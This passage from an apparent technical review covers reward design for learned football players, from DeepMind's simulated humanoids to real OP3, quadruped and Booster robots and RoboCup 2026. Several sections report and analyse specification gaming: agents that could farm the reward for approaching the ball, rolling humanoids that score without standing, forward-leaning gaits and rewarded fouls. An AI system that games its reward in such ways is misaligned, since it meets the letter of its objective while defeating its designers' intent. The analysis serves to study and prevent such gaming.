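The reward for approaching the ball has the same flaw as the bicycle reward of 1998, because a player gains by moving towards the ball and loses nothing by moving away. The program adds up the speed 20 times a second, so each metre of approach to a stationary ball earns 20 before weighting. A player that shuttles towards and away from the ball at 2 metres per second for a whole match covers 45 metres towards it and collects 900. Scoring ends the match and therefore this reward. If a goal counts as 1 before weighting, and ignoring discounting, scoring at once is better only if the weight on goals is more than 900 times the weight on approaching the ball.

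The ball-to-goal reward is harder to exploit. It turns negative when the ball moves away from the goal, so without discounting, its total depends only on how much closer the ball has come, as in potential-based shaping. The throw-in rule may leave a loophole, since a player could kick the ball out beside the opponents' goal, have the program move it back without a penalty, and earn reward for the same few metres again. Liu and colleagues do not report that any player did this.

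### Letting match results set the weights

The weights decide whether shaping helps or invites farming, and a designer can hardly guess them in advance. Liu and colleagues therefore adjusted them during training with a method called population-based training:

1. The program creates 32 agents, each with its own network, reward weights, discount factors and learning rates.
2. For each match it draws four agents at random and splits them into two teams. Each agent learns from its own weighted reward.
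3. The program updates the agents' Elo ratings from the result of the match alone, using each team's average rating.
4. Once an agent has learned from 2 billion frames of play, and again after every further 400 million, the program compares it with another agent picked at random. If the ratings give it an expected score below 0.47, it receives a copy of the other agent's network.
5. A coin flip for each weight, discount factor and learning rate decides whether the agent keeps its own value or takes the other agent's. Each value then has a 10 per cent chance of a random change of about 20 per cent.

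An agent with a heavy weight on approaching the ball may well learn to shuttle, because it still maximises its own weighted reward. But shuttling does not win matches, and shaping rewards do not count towards the Elo rating, so the agent's rating falls. Once its expected score against a better agent drops below 0.47, the better agent's network replaces its own, which removes the shuttling habit. The agent also has an even chance of taking the better agent's lower weight. If it keeps the heavy weight, it may learn to shuttle and fall behind again. Over many such rounds, weights that lead to farming should become rare.

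In the experiment, the reward weight for approaching the ball soon fell relative to the others. The weight for conceding a goal drifted towards zero early in training and rose again near the end, so the agents learned to attack before learning to defend. In simulated sumo, by contrast, the designers gradually reduced the shaping reward to zero on a fixed schedule.

The discount factors also diverged, as the population came to value goals further and further ahead but approached the ball only for short-term reward. A goal 10 seconds away keeps 82 per cent of its value at a discount factor of 0.999, but only 13 per cent at 0.99. A short horizon limits how much an agent can gain by farming the reward for approaching the ball. At a discount factor of 0.9, even running at the ball without pause at 2 metres per second is worth only 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20.

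### Where the safeguard can fail

Selection by match results depends on differences between agents. If all 32 agents farm the same reward to the same extent, they win equally often and no rating falls. Selection then has no effect until learning or a mutation produces an agent that plays better.

Mild farming can also stay above the threshold. An expected score of 0.47 corresponds to a rating gap of about 21 points, so an agent whose habit lowers its expected score from 0.50 to 0.48 keeps its network. Even a harmful habit can last for a while, because a win against an equal opponent adds only 0.05 points to a rating and a 21-point gap takes hundreds of results to build up. A poor reward weight can last longer still, because an agent that receives an excellent network has an even chance of keeping its own bad weight. Ratings from a single match do not identify a player that leaves the work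 to its teammate, but random teams help because such a player lowers the results of every team it joins.

The method corrects only the shaping rewards. If agents can win matches by exploiting a flaw in the physics or the rules, those that do so get high ratings, and the program copies their networks to the rest of the population.

### From chasing the ball to passing

For roughly the first 5 billion steps, both teammates chased the ball. Their speed towards it rose quickly, and they spent less and less time at least 5 metres apart. Both trends then reversed. Liu and colleagues added no rule against crowding, and they link the change to the falling weight of the reward for approaching the ball. The timing fits this explanation, but they describe no comparison that keeps the shaping rewards and fixes their weights. The change could have had other causes; for example, the players might have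 stopped crowding as they got better at scoring.

The researchers counted a pass whenever two teammates kicked the ball in succession, and an interception whenever the ball went from a player on one team to an opponent. Neither total changed much during training. These totals are weak evidence about passing, because two teammates who crowd the ball will often touch it in turn by accident. Passes of more than 10 metres are less likely to be accidental, and they became much more common. Interceptions over the same distance stayed level, and long passes ended up just as frequent.

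The researchers got clearer evidence from a staged situation in which one player had the ball, both opponents stood in front of it in the centre, and its teammate waited on the left or the right. They ran the same agent from two points in training, for 100 episodes with the teammate on each side, and counted events in the first five seconds.

| Training steps | Passes (one side, other side) | Interceptions (one side, other side) |
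|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0, 31 | 100, 90 |
| 80 billion | 76, 56 | 24, 27 |

The policy from earlier in training always tried to dribble, wherever the teammate stood. The later policy usually passed, and in one episode the teammate passed the ball back.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much each player's actions depend on the others. They took a moment from a match, replaced one item in the player's observation, such as its teammate's position, with ten plausible alternatives, and left everything else unchanged. They then compared the policy's action probabilities before and after. Their measure of the difference was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

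D(p‖q) = the average of log(p(a)/q(a)) over actions a drawn from p,

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Early in training the ball's position mattered most by far. From about 5 billion steps, just as the players began to spread out, the positions of other players mattered more and more. Over the next 15 billion steps the teammate's influence also grew larger than that of either opponent.

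### Ranking teams that beat one another in cycles

Liu and colleagues had no human players or hand-written teams to compare against, so they played ten teams from different training schemes against one another. In a million matches, they found a cycle in which team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A.

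Elo ratings concealed this. B ranked first with 1084 points and A fifth with 1016, which implies an expected score of about 60 per cent for B against A, but A did better than B in their matches. Elo ratings also depend on which teams enter. In a tournament of rock, paper and scissors, adding a second scissors player raises rock's win rate from 50 to 67 per cent and lowers paper's to 33 per cent, although no strategy has changed.

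The researchers instead used Nash averaging. Imagine that two people each choose a team to play for them. Either could exploit a predictable choice by the other, so both draw their team from a lottery. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing the odds. If M is the table of win rates and p the list of equilibrium odds, the teams' ratings are

f = M p,

which means that each team's rating is its expected result against a team drawn from the lottery. With two identical scissors players, they share the one-third chance that a single one would have had, and rock, paper and scissors all still rate 0.5.

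Nash averaging gave only three of the ten teams, A, B and C, a non-zero probability. Liu and colleagues tested every agent they trained later against these three, weighting the goal difference against each team by its probability. Elo and Nash averaging disagreed here too. An agent with memory and a separate discount factor for each reward term had the highest Elo rating in a tournament between the newly trained teams. Against A, B and C, it learned faster than a similar agent with a single discount factor but finished with a worse result. The choice of opponents still matters under Nash averaging, because a strategy missing from the original ten teams has no effect on the ratings.

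### Humanoids learn to move, practise and play

The 2021 humanoids have 56 controllable joint movements and choose new target positions every 0.03 seconds. They can collide, fall and shield the ball with their bodies. The ball bounces off the edges of the pitch, so players can no longer exploit throw-ins, and a match continues after a goal. Players are allowed to handle the ball. Liu and colleagues trained them in three stages.

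The researchers began with about 1 hour and 45 minutes of recorded movement by human footballers, which they cut into 1,245 snippets of four to eight seconds. They trained a separate policy to imitate each snippet, then trained a single network to reproduce all the movements. This network, a motion prior, converts 60 numbers describing a short stretch of intended movement into joint commands. The researchers then froze it, so the players afterwards learned only how to choose those 60 numbers. The recordings did not track the ball, so the network contained no ball skills.

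The players then practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling the ball to a moving target, shooting with at most three touches, and kicking the ball to a distant point within a few seconds. For each drill, the researchers chose the best policy from a population and trained a new network to copy it without seeing the target, so the dribbling network, for example, dribbles in no particular direction.

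Finally, a population of 16 agents played two-a-side matches. As well as maximising the weighted rewards, each agent paid a penalty for moving differently from the drills. The penalty was proportional to

D(π ‖ β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄),

where D is the same divergence as before, π is the player's policy, μ₁ to μ₄ are the four drill networks, and the weights β add up to 1. Mixing the drills matters because a player cannot dribble and shoot at the same moment. For any one drill i, the divergence from the mixture is at most D(π ‖ μᵢ) − log βᵢ. With four equal weights, a player that shoots exactly as in the drill therefore has a divergence of at most log 4, or about 1.4, however little it resembles the other three. Four separate penalties would have pulled it towards all the drills at once.

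The matches ran for 80 billion steps, or six weeks. Population-based training adjusted the reward weights and discount factors, as in the earlier study, and also the strength of the drill penalty. Unlike in the earlier study, both members of a team were copies of one agent, and the program used Nash averaging within the population instead of Elo to choose which agents to replace. Nash averaging gives every agent in the equilibrium lottery the maximum rating of 0.5, so an agent with a useful place in a cycle is not rated as weak merely because many others can beat it. Liu and colleagues still used Elo to plot progress, measured against 13 fixed opponents that took no part in training.

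### Which player gets the reward for chasing

The 2021 study also changed the shaping reward that encourages chasing. A player earned a reward for running towards the ball only while it was the closer of the two teammates.

Liu and colleagues write that their shaping rewards do not directly encourage coordination. This is true of passing, but the nearest-player rule weakens one incentive to crowd the ball, so the resulting division of labour is only partly emergent. The table shows what the designers supplied in each study and what they did not.

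| Behaviour | Simple bodies, 2019 | Humanoids, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Running towards the ball | Rewarded for both teammates | Rewarded for the nearer teammate only |
| Moving the ball towards the goal | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Running and turning | Built into the body | Imitated, then practised in drills |
| Dribbling and shooting | Emergent | Practised in drills |
| Getting up after a fall | Not needed | No reward term, but some recordings show it |
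| Long passes | Emergent | Emergent, after a drill in long kicks |
| Spreading out | Emergent | Emergent, with help from the nearest-player rule |

The rule did not prevent crowding at first. For about the first 24 hours of training, both humanoids went for the ball. Liu and colleagues measured this with a statistic called division of labour:

1 − (share of time both teammates are within 2 metres of the ball) / (share of time at least one is).

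The proportion of the time that a player's teammate was elsewhere when the player was near the ball fell during the first day of training, then rose above 85 per cent by the end. The teammate often ran upfield instead.

The shaping reward remained influential. The researchers took one trained player's prediction of its future reward during an attack and split it into the four reward terms. The term for running to the ball was the largest for most of the play. The term for moving the ball towards the goal became important at the first kick, and the scoring term only at the shot. Population-based training had therefore kept the reward for chasing the ball, but balanced the terms so that scoring could take priority at the right moment.

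### Measuring teamwork between humanoids

Liu and colleagues ran modified versions of the earlier study's tests. In the staged situation, they placed the passer deep in its own half and the receiver on one wing, and checked whether the passer's first forward kick went towards the receiver's side. They counted a backward kick, or a first touch by a defender, as half a success, so a player that ignored its teammate would score 50 per cent.

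| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the ball's position compared with the teammate's | 40 times as large | Less than 5 times |
| Influence of the ball's position compared with either opponent's | 700 times as large | Less than 10 times |
| Kicks towards the receiver's side | Below 50% | 60% |
| Correlation between predicted scoring reward and the ball going to the receiver | Negative | 0.2 to 0.4 |
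| Share of passes longer than 10 metres | Below 20% | About 40% |

Only 6 per cent of touches at the end of training were passes of 5 metres or more, and the 60 per cent score in the staged test was only modestly above chance. The change from negative to positive correlation is more informative, because it shows that the players had learned to predict more goals when the ball went to a teammate.

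The researchers also measured off-ball scoring opportunity, a statistic used to analyse professional football. It estimates the chance that a player without the ball will receive a pass, control it and score. Its value for players receiving long passes rose during training, although it was not part of the reward. Players that were better at predicting what would happen next in a match also tended to have higher Elo ratings, but this correlation does not show that prediction made them better.

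None of these measures proves cooperation by itself. A player can react strongly to its teammate just to keep out of its way. Early in training the humanoid passer kicked away from the receiver more often than towards it, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the two may have been avoiding each other. A team can also score highly because both players are good individually. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, tested more direct measures on pairs of simulated predators. They replaced one predator with a partner from another training run or with one that moved at random, then checked whether the original pair caught more prey than its members' separate contributions would predict. They also found that a common statistical measure of dependence between two agents' moves rises when both react to the same situation, even if neither responds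 to the other.

Exchanging partners would be an especially useful test for the humanoids, which trained with copies of themselves, whereas the simple-bodied players trained with teammates from across their own population. If the humanoids passed much worse with a partner from another population, they would have learned a convention specific to their usual teammates more than a general skill.

### Rolling, handball and rewards for teamwork

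Liu and colleagues removed parts of the training scheme to see what each contributed, and trained three populations of players on each version. Without the drills, none of the three learned to play properly. Players in two populations rolled along the floor instead of running, and those in the third ran but moved the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands.

An exploit has to score well, and players with these habits did poorly against the 13 fixed opponents. The habits therefore only resemble exploits, although handling the ball would fail the referee test in real football. Rolling is easier to learn than running, and a player that rolls well gains little from its first clumsy attempts to stand. Selection by match results did not help, probably because the program compared rolling players mainly with other rolling players. The motion prior did not prevent rolling either, because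 about 100 of the 1,245 recorded snippets include dives, slide tackles or players getting up, so the frozen network could produce movement on the ground as well as running.

When the researchers kept the drills and removed both speed rewards, the players learned to score but moved slowly and could not get up after a fall. A goal reward and good examples of movement were therefore not enough to prevent these problems without shaping.

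The researchers also tried rewarding teamwork directly, with one term for kicking the ball towards a teammate and another for spreading out to control more of the pitch. Teams trained with these terms performed well, but generally worse than teams trained without them. Most of their statistics were similar, but the ball's average speed towards the goal was about 30 per cent lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rewards conflicted and that 16 agents were too few to tune so many reward weights.

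### Larger teams since 2025

Recent projects have moved to larger teams, mostly by simplifying control of the body or designing more of the play by hand. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes TiZero, which learned the full eleven-a-side game in Google Research Football, a video-game simulator with ready-made actions. Training took 45 days and combined self-play with a hand-made sequence of practice situations, shaping rewards and a filter on the available actions. *B-Human '26* (2026) describes a system for physical robots that supports up to eleven a side and relies on designed team behaviour.

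In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer*, Taourirte and Mia (2025) trained teams of four simulated NAO robots, small humanoids common in robot football. The robots chose among a few actions such as moving forward, turning and shooting, so the policy did not have to learn to walk. A standard learning algorithm averaged 4.32 goals per match and 82.9 per cent ball control. Adding a layer that plans each robot's direction of travel raised the average to 5.26 goals. The best version also let each robot respond to the average action of its teammates, which keeps the learning problem small as teams grow. It averaged 5.93 goals, 89.1 per cent ball control and 92.3 per cent passing accuracy.

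These figures are weaker evidence of emergent teamwork than the DeepMind results, because the designers rewarded positioning directly. Each robot adds 0.1/d to the reward, where d is its distance from the ball in metres. Possession adds 0.4, and teammates without the ball add more the closer they are to the opponents' goal. The first term encourages all four robots to crowd the ball. A robot that moves from 2 metres away to half a metre raises its contribution from 0.05 to 0.2, even if a teammate already has the ball. The last term instead encourages robots without the ball to move towards the opponents' goal, so their behaviour depends on the balance between the two terms.

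The published reward also contains an apparent error. It combines the terms as

r = 1 / (−log(r_goal + r_close + r_control)).

The reward is 1.4 when the sum is 0.5 and 9.5 when it is 0.9, but it is negative when the sum exceeds 1. Since a goal adds 1 and the other terms are positive, the formula as printed penalises scoring. The robots learned to score, so the program probably used a different version of the formula.

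Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2D-RL*, made an eleven-a-side training environment from RoboCup 2D, a long-running simulated league whose players have simple flat bodies but limited vision. They took particular care to prevent farming. A fixed map gives each ball position a value V, and the team earns a shaping reward only when it can kick the ball and the ball reaches a higher value than at any earlier point in the episode:

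r_t = α · max(0, V_t − M_{t−1}),

where M is the highest value so far. Moving the ball back and forth earns nothing the second time. The undiscounted total can never exceed α(V_max − V_start), whatever the players do.

The cap made the reward safe but very small. In full matches α was 1 and the highest value on the map was 0.57, so a team could receive at most 0.57 from shaping in 3,000 steps, while it lost 1 for every goal it conceded. Shaping made up only 0.19 and 0.27 per cent of the total size of all rewards for the two best learning methods. Those two lost to a hand-written team by averages of 12.8 and 12.7 goals. Players that chose allowed actions at random lost by 19.5, so the two trained teams had learned something, but they scored only two and three goals in 150 matches. A third method did worse than random play, losing by 22.8.

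Qin and colleagues observed little coordinated movement off the ball, players that drifted steadily in one or two directions, and goalkeepers that did not behave like goalkeepers. These results suggest that shared rewards make eleven-a-side football hard to learn. All eleven players receive the same goal and shaping rewards, so a player who makes a useful run away from the ball earns no more than a teammate who stands still. Training lasted 30 million steps, compared with 80 billion for the humanoids, so the results do not show that these methods cannot learn eleven-a-side football.

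Agents did better in smaller practice situations near the goal. With the shaping reward, agents trained with one method scored in 83 per cent of attacks in which a teammate offered support, and in 60 per cent of attacks that required finding a passing lane. The policy still chose only the type of pass, and hand-written code picked the receiver. In some runs, the designers also removed every option except shooting whenever that code classified a shot as possible. Without this restriction, one learned attacker sometimes kept dribbling until the goalkeeper could catch the ball.

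## Football on real robots

Sim-to-real transfer is running a policy trained in simulation on a physical robot. Unlike simulated footballers, real robots can be damaged by falls, and their joints loosen and parts wear out. They also lose their balance on floors that differ slightly from the simulated one. Transfer therefore tests a learned movement in a way that no simulated match can. A gait that depends on a simulator error should fail on a real pitch, but a foul should work as well there as it did in simulation.

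In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to play one-against-one football and ran it on the Robotis OP3, a cheap humanoid 51 centimetres tall with 20 motorised joints. The pitch measures 5 by 4 metres, and ramps along the edges return the ball to play. The policy sends target angles to the joints 40 times a second. It receives the positions of the ball and both robots from motion-capture cameras around the pitch.

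### The reward terms

At each step, the training program multiplies each of these terms by its weight and adds up the results.

| Term | Value before weighting | Weight | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | +1 for a goal | 1000 | Winning |
| Conceding | −1 for a goal against | 1000 | Winning |
| Speed towards the ball | Metres per second | 0.05 | Exploration |
| Forward speed | Metres per second | 0.1 | Exploration |
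| Interference | Minus the cosine of the angle between the player's movement and the direction of the opponent, when they are within 1 metre | 1 | Preventing fouls |
| Out of play | −1 on the ground, out of bounds or in the goal area | 0.5 | Getting up and staying on the pitch |
| Upright posture | +1 for a tilt below 0.2 radians, falling to 0 at 0.4 | 0.02 | Protecting the robot from falls |
| Knee torque | Minus the torque at the knees | 0.01 | Protecting the knee gears |

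The last two terms are included for the sake of the physical robot and do not directly help it win a match. The interference penalty also protects the hardware from some collisions.

With these weights, the robot would gain little by collecting the speed rewards instead of scoring. At a discount factor of 0.99, walking upright towards the ball for ever at 0.57 metres per second would earn about 0.106 per step, for a discounted total of 10.6, while a goal is worth 1000. In simulated sumo, by contrast, standing for ever was worth exactly as much as winning.

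The goal reward is also large enough that a foul can increase a robot's total reward despite the interference term. Suppose a robot charges straight at its opponent for 1.5 seconds, or 60 steps. The discounted penalty is about 45, while a goal immediately afterwards is worth 547. The charge increases the robot's expected return if it raises the chance of that goal by more than about 8 percentage points.

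The cosine in the penalty may also leave a loophole. It is negative when the robot moves away from the opponent, and the published description does not specify whether the penalty can fall below zero. If it can, retreating earns a reward, and because the term ignores speed, a robot could gain reward overall by approaching quickly and backing away slowly. Haarnoja and colleagues do not report any robot doing this.

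### Getting up and scoring as separate skills

With a reward for goals alone, the simulated agents never learned to stand. They rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. With the shaping terms, including the penalty for being on the ground, they got up and then stood still. The simulated humanoid teams that trained without drills had also rolled along the floor, but they played badly, whereas these agents scored goals by rolling. Scoring this way is a clear case of specification gaming, and it does not obviously need unrealistic physics.

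Haarnoja and colleagues solved the problem by training two skills first. The scoring skill practised against an untrained opponent that fell over almost immediately, and each episode ended if the learner fell. The getting-up skill learned to reach a series of poses from the manufacturer's own script for standing up. The two skills then guided a single policy for the whole match. When the robot is upright, training maximises

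(1 − λ) E[Q(s, a)] − λ D(π ‖ π_score),

where Q(s, a) is the predicted future reward after action a, π is the new policy, π_score is the scoring skill and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the robot is on the ground, the getting-up skill takes the place of π_score, with its own λ. A λ of 1 makes the new policy copy the skill, and a λ of 0 leaves it free to pursue the match reward. The program raises λ while the predicted reward is below a set threshold and lowers it to 0 above the threshold, so the policy can eventually outgrow both skills.

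The designers also withheld all positive rewards from a robot on the ground, so it earned nothing for a goal until it had stood up.

In this second stage the robot played against its own earlier policies. Its opponents came from the first quarter of the saved policies, so the opposition improved slowly. Drawing from all the saved policies made training unstable and gave worse results. In humanoid sumo, by contrast, drawing from the most recent half worked best, which supports the view that the best choice of past opponents depends on the game. A third version trained against six fixed opponents. Against those same six, it did slightly worse than the self-play version, which had never trained directly against them.

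### Preparing for a real floor

The researchers measured how a real motor responds and fitted the simulated motors to those measurements. They then varied the simulation from match to match, a technique called domain randomisation. The changes covered floor friction, errors in the joint angles, the position of the motion sensor, delays of 10 to 50 milliseconds, and an extra mass of up to half a kilogram on the torso. They also pushed the simulated robot every one to three seconds. Policies trained without the variation and pushes fell every step or two on the real robot and could not score.

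The upright and knee reward terms came from experience with real robots. Agents often learned to lean forward, which made their gait faster in simulation but frequently toppled the physical robot. This is a mild physics exploit, and it became apparent as soon as the agents were transferred to real robots. Rewarding an upright posture reduced the leaning.

Fast gaits and hard kicks worked on the real robot, but the impacts broke gears in its knees. Haarnoja and colleagues penalised torque peaks above 5 newton-metres. The penalty's weight is small compared with the reward for a goal, but it affects the choice of gait. Moving 0.1 metres per second faster towards the ball earns 0.015 more reward per step from the two speed terms, and an extra 1.5 newton-metres of penalised torque cancels that gain. With both terms in place, the policies rarely broke knee gears.

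Hip joints still worked loose and angle sensors drifted out of calibration, so the robots needed regular maintenance. The researchers had strengthened the hips mechanically and added bumpers to the torso, but did not include a reward term for hip wear. Performance also depended heavily on the battery, because the motors in simulation always supplied the requested torque. The robots could play for only 5 to 10 minutes per charge.

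### Comparison with scripted skills

The OP3 comes with hand-written routines for walking, turning, kicking and getting up. The researchers tuned the walking and turning routines on a real robot, then ran 10 trials of each skill.

| Skill | Scripted | Learned, real robot | Learned, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| Turning speed | 0.71 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s | 3.19 rad/s |
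| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s | 0.73 s |
| Ball speed from a standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 2.12 m/s |

The learned policy kicked the ball at 2.77 metres per second with a run-up. The scripted kick cannot use a run-up because it does not react to the ball's position.

Most of the gains carried over from simulation to the real robot, which even walked faster than the simulated one. But the turning figure excludes falls. The learned policy fell in 3 of 13 trials, which the researchers repeated, while the scripted routine did not fall in 10 consecutive trials. Under the learned policy, the robot spins on the corner of one foot, which makes the turn four times as fast as the scripted one but evidently less safe. The risk may be worthwhile in a match, because the robot gets up in under a second.

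To test a longer sequence of actions, the researchers laid the robot on its front and gave it 10 seconds to stand up and score. It succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts in simulation and 29 of 50 in reality. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

### Tactics against an opponent

The policy learned to defend without a reward term for defensive positioning. In all 10 simulated trials with a stationary opponent next to the ball, the robot walked to the line between the ball and its own goal before approaching the ball. When the opponent was elsewhere, the robot went straight to the ball. Some RoboCup teams program this defensive behaviour by hand.

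The robot also adapted its steps, taking about 30 short ones to approach an opponent with the ball and about 20 longer ones to reach a loose ball. Human defenders use short steps to stay ready to react, but Haarnoja and colleagues are unsure whether this explains the robot's short steps. In 10 trials on the physical pitch with an opponent standing in its path, the robot walked round the opponent every time and scored in 9. In matches it also shielded the ball with its body.

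The control trials show that the robot responds to its opponent and does not just follow a fixed route. But the opponent stood still in every trial, so they provide little evidence of how well the tactics work against an active player. The videos of full matches also don't establish how often the robots push each other.

### Playing from an onboard camera

In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) removed the motion-capture system. The robot relies only on a 40-by-30-pixel image from its head camera and readings from its joints and motion sensor. The researchers built a realistic simulated view from photographs of the real pitch and varied its lighting, colours and background. They also gave the policy a memory, because the ball is often out of sight.

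The researchers kept the same reward, which had no term for finding or watching the ball. The robots still learned to turn and scan the pitch when they lost sight of the ball. In one test, the researchers let the robot move only its head, and it followed a rolling ball with the camera. This is an emergent tactic in the strict sense, and it works on the physical robot with balls of several colours and sizes. The robots also blocked shots and shielded the ball. The game still had no rule against fouls, so only the interference penalty directly discouraged them.

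| Penalty test | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with motion capture | 82% | 58% |
| Policy with onboard camera | 86% | 40% |

The camera policy did as well as the other policy in simulation, but its success rate fell from 86 per cent there to 40 per cent on the real pitch. That fall is much too large to be chance, but the 18-point gap between the two policies on the real pitch is uncertain because the camera policy made only 20 attempts. Tirumala and colleagues attribute the fall to lighting, motion blur, sensor noise and slightly uneven ground. None of this suggests that the camera policy had been exploiting the simulator, since a policy that plays well without exploits can also fail to transfer.

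### Four-legged teams

Teamwork raises the question of contact again, because a player can help a teammate by getting in an opponent's way. Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, trained Unitree Go1 robots to play one against one and two against one. They divided control between learned skills and a learned strategy:

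- Three separate policies walk, dribble and kick. Each sends commands to the joints 50 times a second.
- A strategy policy, which attackers or defenders share with their own teammates, chooses a skill and one of eight directions five times a second. It can also tell the robot to stop.

The researchers trained the skills first and reused them in both kinds of match, so the strategy policy could not develop strange gaits that only work in simulation. Separating skills from strategy also made learning much easier. Against a stationary opponent, the two-level system won 98.3 per cent of simulated matches, compared with 37.5 per cent for a single policy that controlled the joints directly.

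Attackers and defenders took turns training. While the attackers learned, they played against a frozen pool of past defenders. When their win rate plus half their draw rate reached a threshold, the program added these attackers to the attackers' pool and switched to training the defenders. At first the attackers shot at goal, but they later learned to pass when the defender closed in and to dribble when it did not. They also learned not to use a fourth skill, stopping an incoming ball, because kicking or dribbling it immediately was faster, and the designers then removed that skill.

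In one-against-one matches, including matches between real robots, the attacker bounced the ball off a wall and into the goal. This obeys real physics and is allowed in indoor football with walls, but on an ordinary pitch the ball would have gone out of play. Whether the tactic is acceptable therefore depends on which game the designers have in mind.

In the two-against-one game, one attacker learned to block the defender's path while its teammate moved the ball forward. The researchers present this as sophisticated cooperation. In human football, a referee may penalise a player for blocking an opponent when the ball is not nearby.

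The published reward weights help explain the blocking. An attacker receives −3 for being too close to another robot and −5 when an opponent is close to the ball. If each penalty applies in full at every decision, an attacker that blocks the defender from reaching the ball loses 3 instead of 5, so it benefits from blocking even before its team scores a goal, which is worth 1000.

Su and colleagues also limited collisions with a rule outside the reward. When the strategy policy tells a robot to walk, a program predicts whether the robot will collide with another and, if so, prevents the movement. The policy can't ignore this rule when a goal is near, as it might ignore a penalty. But the rule covers only walking towards other robots, so a player can still stand in a defender's way.

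The physical robots used laser scanners to locate the ball and themselves, and played without a central controller, in one case with a human teammate. The paper shows successful passes, interceptions and goals but gives no win rates for the real matches. In simulation, the final attackers beat a simple ball-chasing defender 89.2 per cent of the time from familiar starting positions, but 68.9 per cent of the time when they started from a wider area.

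### Skills for larger humanoids

Falls and collisions do more damage when robots are larger. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, trained a kicking policy for the Booster T1, which is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. They used a motion prior, a second network that learned to tell recorded human movement from the robot's. The policy earned a reward for movements that resembled the recordings.

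When Wang and colleagues left out the motion prior, the robot's feet struck the ground in rapid alternation and it kicked aggressively. They warn that such a policy can score well in simulation with physically implausible movements. More penalties might also prevent this, but someone would have to find and tune them for each task. With the prior, the real robot made 10 attempts from each of several ball positions, scoring on about 80 to 90 per cent from positions towards the front of the field and 60 to 70 per cent from harder ones further back. These rates were close to those in simulation, and the robot did not fall in any trial.

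The reward also penalizes falling, hitting anything with a part of the body other than the feet, and pushing joints past their limits. But the policy does not observe other robots, so it can neither learn to avoid an opponent nor deliberately foul one. The researchers applied random pushes in training to prepare it for contact. A team from Tsinghua University won the adult-size humanoid competition at RoboCup 2025 with a system that included the policy as one module, so other parts of the system had to deal with opponents.

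Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, trained the same model of robot with a reward for the ball's speed towards the goal:

r = min(6, v · d),

where v is the ball's velocity and d is a direction of length 1 pointing at the goal. They capped the reward at 6 to stop the policy from exploiting it with excessively fast shots. The cap removes the incentive for extra speed without requiring the designer to predict how the robot would produce it.

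Xu and colleagues also found that fixed penalties for jerky or violent movement are least effective just before a kick, when the large expected reward outweighs even large penalties. In the last stage of training, they therefore used constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises the task reward while keeping certain costs below set limits. This reduced leg jitter and unsafe sharp turns. The real robot scored 66.7 per cent of the time on average across five arrangements of ball and goal.

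Other work has broadened the range of skills. *SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, September 2026) reports a single policy that traps, dribbles and shoots, with an average success rate of 72.5 per cent over four tasks on a real humanoid. An external program chooses the skill and the robot has no opponent, so the policy does not have to develop its own tactics.

### Skild AI's self-play humanoid

The robotics company Skild AI returned to competition on a much larger scale. According to the company's own account, *Physical Self-Play* (2026), Skild AI trained a humanoid policy in simulation against recent versions of itself, with scoring as the only objective. The policy could barely walk in the first few simulated months and could stand up after a fall by the time it was "college-aged". It later learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle. After 140 years of simulated play,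 the company ran the policy on a physical robot and published a video of a match.

That is about 56 times as much simulated play as Haarnoja and colleagues used to train their two skills and match policy combined. Their robot learned to get up in 70 simulated days with the help of a scripted sequence of poses. If Skild AI's comparison with a student's age is roughly literal, learning without such help took many years longer.

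The post does not report win rates, the number of trials, or how often the robots fell, fouled each other or broke, and it does not compare the policy with another method. A reader cannot tell from a video whether "tackling" means taking the ball or knocking the opponent over, or how often either happened.

It is also unclear what "a single objective" covers. Skild AI writes that it did not hand-craft rewards for dribbling, shielding or tackling, but it publishes no list of reward terms, so it could still have penalized knee torque or bad posture. The policy's starting point is unclear too. The post introduces the result as further training for a strong base model, of a kind that learns from human movement, but then describes a policy that could barely walk. The difference matters because Haarnoja and colleagues' agents rolled to the ball when goals were their only reward. Staying upright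 would be much more surprising in a policy trained from scratch than in one that had already learned from human movement.

### RoboCup 2026

RoboCup, an annual robot competition, shows how football robots behave when other teams and referees are involved. Its founders set the goal of beating the human World Cup champions by 2050. *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026* (Smith, 2026) reports that two German teams, B-Human and HTWK Robots, played the first match with eleven humanoids on each side. Both used robots from Booster Robotics.

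B-Human won every match it played in its division at RoboCup 2026, with three or five robots a side. According to the team's paper, *B-Human '26*, only part of its system learned from data.

| Part of the system | How the team made it |
|---|---|
| Walking, kicking and getting up | Reinforcement learning |
| Detecting the ball and other robots | A neural network trained on labelled images |
| Estimating where the robot, ball and other players are | Hand-written filters |
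| Tactics, roles and positions | Hand-written |
| Choosing a pass | Hand-written scores for the chance of a successful pass and of a goal |

The learned movements are fast, with a walking speed of up to 2 metres per second, and according to the paper, they made the older team software effective. That software assigns players to positions to minimise the longest distance any player has to walk. Programmers also wrote the division of labour into it, so it normally sends only one player to the ball. The simulated humanoids needed a day of training before they stopped crowding the ball.

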